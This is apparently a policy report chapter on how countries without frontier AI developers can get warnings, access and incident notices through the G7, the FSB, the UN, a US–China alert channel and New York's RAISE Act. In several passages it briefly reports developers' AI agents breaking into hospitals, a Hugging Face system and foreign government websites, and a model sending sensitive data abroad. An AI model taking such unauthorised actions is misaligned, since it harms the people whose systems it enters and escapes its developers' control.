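A supervisor can limit how its banks use Kimi K3 without China's cooperation. But it needs help from abroad to learn that a stronger model is about to appear, or that a developer's AI agent has broken into a local hospital. Foreign and finance ministries can ask for that help on its behalf. Their talks in 2025 and 2026 produced several joint statements, some shared tests and a promised alert channel, but almost nothing that a government could enforce.

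### Statements, report formats and shared tests

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, in June 2026, days after Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) reports that they promised closer cooperation on advanced AI and discussed giving other countries access to American models as "trusted partners". Such access would help G7 countries strengthen their cyber defences, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. At a closed lunch, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led alliance that would set AI rules. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

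Nine days after the summit, the Commerce Department approved the first "trusted partners", all of them American. The other leaders may still have helped persuade Washington to lift the whole order at the end of the month.

Financial officials have their own forums, such as the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors. The group's September 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity described the risks but set no requirements for banks. Its exercises are probably more useful, because they let officials practise working together before a real attack. In April 2024, members rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on banks in several countries.

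The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the financial authorities of the G20 countries and a few others. In April 2025 it published a common format for reporting cyber and other operational incidents. If supervisors in Singapore and Frankfurt both adopt it, a bank that operates in both cities could send them much the same report. In October 2025 the FSB warned that financial firms might come to rely on too few AI suppliers. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, is also governor of the Bank of England, but holding both posts did not get British banks access to Mythos.

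Government testing institutes have produced more technical results. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 members published a joint exercise that tested AI agents in several languages for leaks of private data, fraud and hacking. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently, so the exercise improved their methods but did not warn the public about any particular model. Britain and the United States published results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, showing how shared testing can help defenders. Members still have to negotiate their own access to closed models.

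The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel's yearly report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. A ministry without its own scientists can use the panel's report, but neither the panel nor the dialogue can make a developer do anything.

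### The American and Chinese alert channel

The two countries with frontier developers also began to negotiate with each other. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Afterwards Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). That week Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up such a channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use nearly identical words to promise a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The main difference is that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

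The two governments apparently agreed to have a channel before agreeing how to use it. The announcements did not specify which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A week later, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

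Bessent told Axios that the talks covered AI agents out of human control and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also said the Chinese had not realised how powerful their own open models were until incidents such as a Kimi model sending sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. That would give Beijing its own reason to want warnings, but only the American side has given this account.

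In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The AI agreement Bessent described afterwards was that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). President Biden and Xi had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither government has explained how the new pledge will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

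BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on AI safety. But Bessent's account mentions no new rules for developers, and Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials warned about an AI agent may suspect that the reported accident was an attack. A list of incidents that always require a call would help by making the calls routine.

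Other countries have no part in the channel. If an American developer's agents broke into hospitals in China and Brazil, Washington would be committed to warning only Beijing. Sedensky quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks the channel sets a precedent that other countries may follow. Brazil could ask for the same arrangement, and American officials would struggle to explain why they would warn a rival but not a friendly country.

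| Channel | Main result in 2025 and 2026 | Use to a regulator in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| G7 leaders | A statement, and talks about access | Supports a later request for access |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | A statement on AI and cybersecurity | Contacts and shared practice for a crisis |
| Financial Stability Board | A common incident format and a report on AI suppliers | Can adopt the format in its own rules |
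| Network of testing institutes | Shared tests of AI agents | Can reuse the methods |
| United Nations | A scientific panel and an annual dialogue | Evidence, and a seat in the discussion |
| United States and China | A promised alert channel | A precedent to cite |
| Separate talks with Washington | British testing resumed, and the UAE gained easier chip imports | Depends on what the country can offer |

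The UAE's bargain is the only result in the table with clear legal effect, because the United States put it into a published rule.

### What would a useful agreement contain?

Two Cold War agreements show that an agreement can be useful even if it requires little of governments. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had negotiated a convention on nuclear accidents. If radiation may reach another country, the state where the accident happened must tell that country what happened, when and where. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Neither agreement restricted what a government could build, which made both easier to accept. An AI agreement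 limited to sharing information would have the same advantage.

With **notice before release**, other governments would know when a model was due, how it had performed on tests of dangerous abilities, and whether the developer would publish its weights. Washington could warn an ally during the 30 days that the June executive order gives American agencies to examine a model. It would not have to hand over the model, and it could still secure American systems first. With two weeks' warning, a bank could install overdue patches and put more staff on watch, though it could not repair flaws that nobody had found.

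**Notice of incidents** should cover any unauthorised access by a developer's agents to a computer in the other country, even if it was unintended and did no damage. A rule limited to serious harm would have missed most of the incidents of 2026. The notice should identify the affected system, the time, the method and any data taken, and the developer should preserve its records. A confidential channel between governments would let each country learn who the victims on its territory are, whom Anthropic did not name in its July disclosure, without making their names public.

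**Access for defenders** requires the home government's consent as well as the developer's. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how countries without frontier developers should obtain AI, Anton Leicht recommends agreements between governments and major developers. A government would negotiate its own use of the models and secure guarantees that local companies could rely on in their contracts. Leicht points out that an ordinary subscription offers little protection, because the developer can change its prices and products and the customer usually can't enforce the conditions of access.

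**Notice before a supplier withdraws access** is the hardest promise to obtain. Leicht says a country that imports AI faces three dangers: the supplier could raise its prices, divert scarce computing power to other uses, or cut the country off. Competing suppliers protect a buyer against high prices and, to some extent, against shortages. To prepare for a cut-off, Leicht suggests secure domestic data centres for national security work and a weaker developer such as Mistral as a shared European fallback.

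Leicht calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's reputation and its companies' business for years. But the June order came from a government that had no dispute with most of the countries affected. An agreement therefore needs to cover hurried decisions by friendly governments as well as hostile ones. Governments almost always reserve the right to act immediately for national security, so a country could more realistically ask for a few days' notice in ordinary cases. In an emergency, it could ask for a same-day call and continued service for a short list of hospitals and utilities.

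A country without a frontier developer cannot offer notice of its own releases in return, but it can share evidence from attacks on its networks, test results in its own languages, and quick warnings when it finds a way around a model's safeguards. If it buys from the developer, it can make part of the contract depend on timely notice. Failing to give notice would then cost the developer money, even though the promise between the governments carried no penalty.

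### Could New York's safety reports cross borders?

Some of the information that foreign regulators want will soon reach a regulator in New York. The state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules for frontier developers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The department can choose to share incident reports with other government bodies (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

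In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that the state use this power to share confidential reports with other American states through an existing secure platform for financial regulation. A state such as Alabama could then learn the basic facts of a reported incident without issuing a subpoena. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products.

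The same platform could in principle send reports to the Australian or Kenyan government. "Other governmental entities" might include foreign ones, though New York's lawyers would have to confirm that reading. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign governments, but state agencies often sign non-binding memoranda with foreign counterparts. The Department of Financial Services also supervises foreign banks' branches in New York, so it has experience working with regulators abroad.

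Confidentiality would be a more serious obstacle. A report may describe an unrepaired flaw or a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards, and each new recipient could leak it. Companies might also write less candidly if they expected foreign prosecutors to read their reports. New York could send a short warning to all its partners and the full report only to countries whose systems were affected. Recipients could promise to use a report only for supervision and to consult New York before acting on it, as bank supervisors agreed to do with customers' names in 1996.

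Even a broad sharing agreement would cover only the incidents that developers have to report. California's reporting duty did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and New York has aligned some of its key definitions with California's. If New York's regulator reads its law as narrowly, it may have no report to share about the next breach of a foreign government website. The federal government could also object, as it did for a time to early British testing.

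Laws in California, New York and Illinois avoid duplicate paperwork by letting developers meet some state duties through substantially equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026)). Australia could do something similar in the reporting law it plans for 2027 by accepting a report written for New York, as long as the developer sent the Australian government a copy. Complying would then cost the company almost nothing, so it would have little reason to object.

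### Markets, machines and electricity

Countries can sometimes get more than goodwill alone would bring them, because developers need customers, chips and sites for their data centres. The developer in the earlier example would lose €3 billion a year by leaving the EU, but only €30 million by leaving a country where its sales are a hundredth as large. That country could not make the company accept a condition costing €100 million a year, but it might well obtain incident notices that cost €1 million.

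Four such countries acting together could threaten a loss of €120 million, enough to make accepting the expensive condition worthwhile. Ten could threaten €300 million, but the developer could reduce the threat to €90 million, which it would need to do by persuading seven to leave. If each would leave for discounts worth €10 million a year, the developer would pay €70 million, which is €30 million less than complying would cost. The coalition can prevent this by making membership valuable, for example by sharing test results and warnings only among members. If each country valued its membership at €15 million, buying off seven would cost at least €105 million, and complying would be cheaper.

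The chip supply chain gives a few countries a different kind of power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's processors, so the Netherlands could in theory restrict the growth of every American developer. Such a restriction would take effect slowly, because TSMC already has many machines and developers could keep using the processors they own. ASML also makes a crucial part, the light source, in San Diego, and Washington could stop its export. So far the Netherlands has used its licensing power to support American policy by refusing to let these machines go to China.

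Foreign governments can retaliate quickly, as China did against the Netherlands in 2025. On 30 September, the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen, because it feared the loss of European technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished most of the company's chips, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, lasted longer. China imposed them in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the White House was still trying to restore normal supplies in September 2026 (Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). A large economy can withstand such a dispute for much longer than a small one.

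Countries with cheap electricity or good sites can set conditions before a data centre opens. Suppose power costs €40 less per megawatt-hour in Norway than at a developer's next-best site. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts throughout the year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, so the developer would save about €35 million a year by building in Norway. The developer should be willing to accept Norwegian conditions that cost less than that, such as strict protection for any model weights stored there. Norway could also enforce these conditions, because the computers would be on its territory.

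Norway's bargaining position improves once the developer has built the data centre, because the developer can't move it. Developers know this and will ask for guarantees against new demands before they invest. But hosting the computers would not protect Norway from another order like the one in June.

### What retaliation can cost

In June 2025 Canada was about to collect a tax on large digital companies, most of them American. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada abandoned it two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In December the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, over their efforts to regulate or combat harmful online content. A regulator considering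 an AI rule therefore has to consider the risk of tariffs on exports such as cars, restrictions on chip supplies and perhaps travel bans on its own officials.

Governments can also use technology agreements as leverage in other disputes. Leicht considers the 2025 Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States close to the kind of arrangement importing countries need, but notes that it has stalled. The United States suspended talks on it in December 2025 after disagreements over unrelated matters, including food standards and Britain's digital services tax.

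Developers can also withhold products on their own initiative. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models from European customers, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. If a bank needs a model to find flaws in its software, a delay in getting it could do more harm than the risk the regulation was meant to reduce.

The threat of retaliation does not always stop regulators of large markets from acting. Eleven days after Trump's August threat, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case. The United States buys about three-quarters of Canada's exports but only about a fifth of what the EU exports outside the bloc, so the Commission could take a risk that Ottawa could not.

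Some proposals go much further than trade pressure. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter a rival from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking data centres. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* describes a proposal by the groups Conjecture and ControlAI under which countries without frontier developers would threaten an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Leicht objects that this plan gives participants no way to back down and rewards any country that defects. Only governments, not regulators, have the authority to make either kind of threat. It would also be hard to tell when a project had become dangerous enough to attack, and a developer could spread its work across many sites. An attack could break international law and start a war, and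 the countries least able to retaliate would be the most exposed.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

Leicht thinks countries without frontier developers should stop trying to control how the United States and China develop AI. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool, but doubts that Brussels could enforce a truly burdensome requirement, because the developer would ask the American government for help and Washington would use its economic power against the EU. He has even less confidence in international bodies, because the UN can't impose anything that a major power rejects.

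He also argues that the conditions that once let Europe influence foreign companies have disappeared. European privacy law spread partly because mid-level officials worked out the details while political leaders paid little attention. AI now matters to presidents and voters, so American politicians notice any foreign rule and can gain support by opposing it. On this view, even a Democratic administration would not welcome European control over American AI companies.

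Leicht also expects such efforts to backfire. American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety rules as "European-style", and campaigners who openly plan to constrain the United States from abroad make treaties harder to negotiate. At home, a government uses its limited influence on a global benefit while its own companies and workers need help. Leicht would rather countries put experts and money into protecting themselves against misuse, securing their supply of AI and limiting the economic damage. He considers it "economically suicidal" for countries to use their positions in the chip supply chain to halt AI development, although *Import Imperatives* urges them to use those positions to negotiate access.

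The retaliation of 2025 and Trump's rejection in Shenzhen of global AI rules support this argument's claim about power. The Commission has also not yet tried to impose a costly change on an American developer under the AI Act. The evidence that foreign regulation damages the cause of safety in America is weaker. Leicht describes how opponents use the European label, but does not show that a particular American safety law failed because of it. By December 2026, three American states had frontier AI laws and Congress was considering several bills, so the label had at least not stopped lawmakers from acting.

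Supporters can also reply that outside regulation may provide information even when it cannot control development. Leicht doubts that Europe's reporting rules add much to California's. But Brussels says the EU's Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, while California's narrower duty did not cover even the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not file the report, so the Commission got no timely warning, though the rule did give it a basis for asking questions.

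Leicht's division between national interests and global safety is also too sharp. When an American company's agents enter an Australian government website, Australia has an ordinary national interest in how that company contains its tests. Australian voters would see a demand for prompt notice or better isolation as serving their own interests, even though it concerns development in California. Australia may also find allies for that demand in California, whose attorney general wants a court to order changes at OpenAI.

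Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions partly to test Leicht's case. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers to evaluate models, so there is only one example from which to judge whether such duties work. They accept that countries acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers. But they think these countries can still set up the practical arrangements a treaty would need, and close gaps in their own laws, without waiting for one. They also cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can serve as a base. If that is right, a country gains by setting up contact points and common report formats now, even if no treaty follows for years.

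Leicht is probably right that outsiders cannot stop American or Chinese development against the home government's wishes. His argument is much less persuasive against requests for warnings, which the home state can grant with little difficulty and which serve the requesting country's own security. Both positions support spending on better defences for banks, which need them whether or not their governments obtain an agreement.

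### What can one small state ask for, and what can a coalition?

| Request | One small state | A coalition with a large combined market |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents on its territory | Realistic, with a named contact on each side | Realistic, with one deadline and format for all |
| Notice before release | A confidential briefing | Test results and an agreed period to prepare |
| Testing before release | A place in another country's tests | A joint institute with its own access |
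| Access for defenders | A short list of critical operators | Common criteria, with guarantees in a joint contract |
| Notice before withdrawal | A promise to consult | Continued service for listed operators, with compensation |
| Power to stop training or release abroad | Not realistic | Not realistic without the home government |

A small state should begin by asking for information that already exists. It can ask developers for copies of the incident reports they send to Brussels, California or New York, and ask Washington for the kind of alert it has promised Beijing. Neither request requires a developer to change its model, and a refusal would be awkward to defend after an incident. The state also needs someone on duty to receive the warning, because a government can easily waste days of notice, as Australia did when an email sat in a public inbox.

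A coalition can ask for things that cost the developer money, but its members must first agree on what to ask for. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have at least one provision in each of the four areas, from risk assessment to incident reporting. But three-quarters of the binding instruments in the sample do not define general-purpose AI. If ten regulators ask for notice of "serious incidents" under ten different laws, a developer can reasonably complain that it does not know what to report. A common definition and reporting form would remove that objection, and members could adopt both before deciding whether to threaten anything.

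Who joins also affects what the coalition asks for. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty. Five were Latin American, six were rich countries, and none were African. A coalition of wealthy states might bargain mainly for access for large banks, while Kenya or Ghana might care more about free warnings and help with repairs. If the coalition leaves those countries out, a developer can offer them separate terms, and attackers can use their poorly defended networks to reach everyone else.
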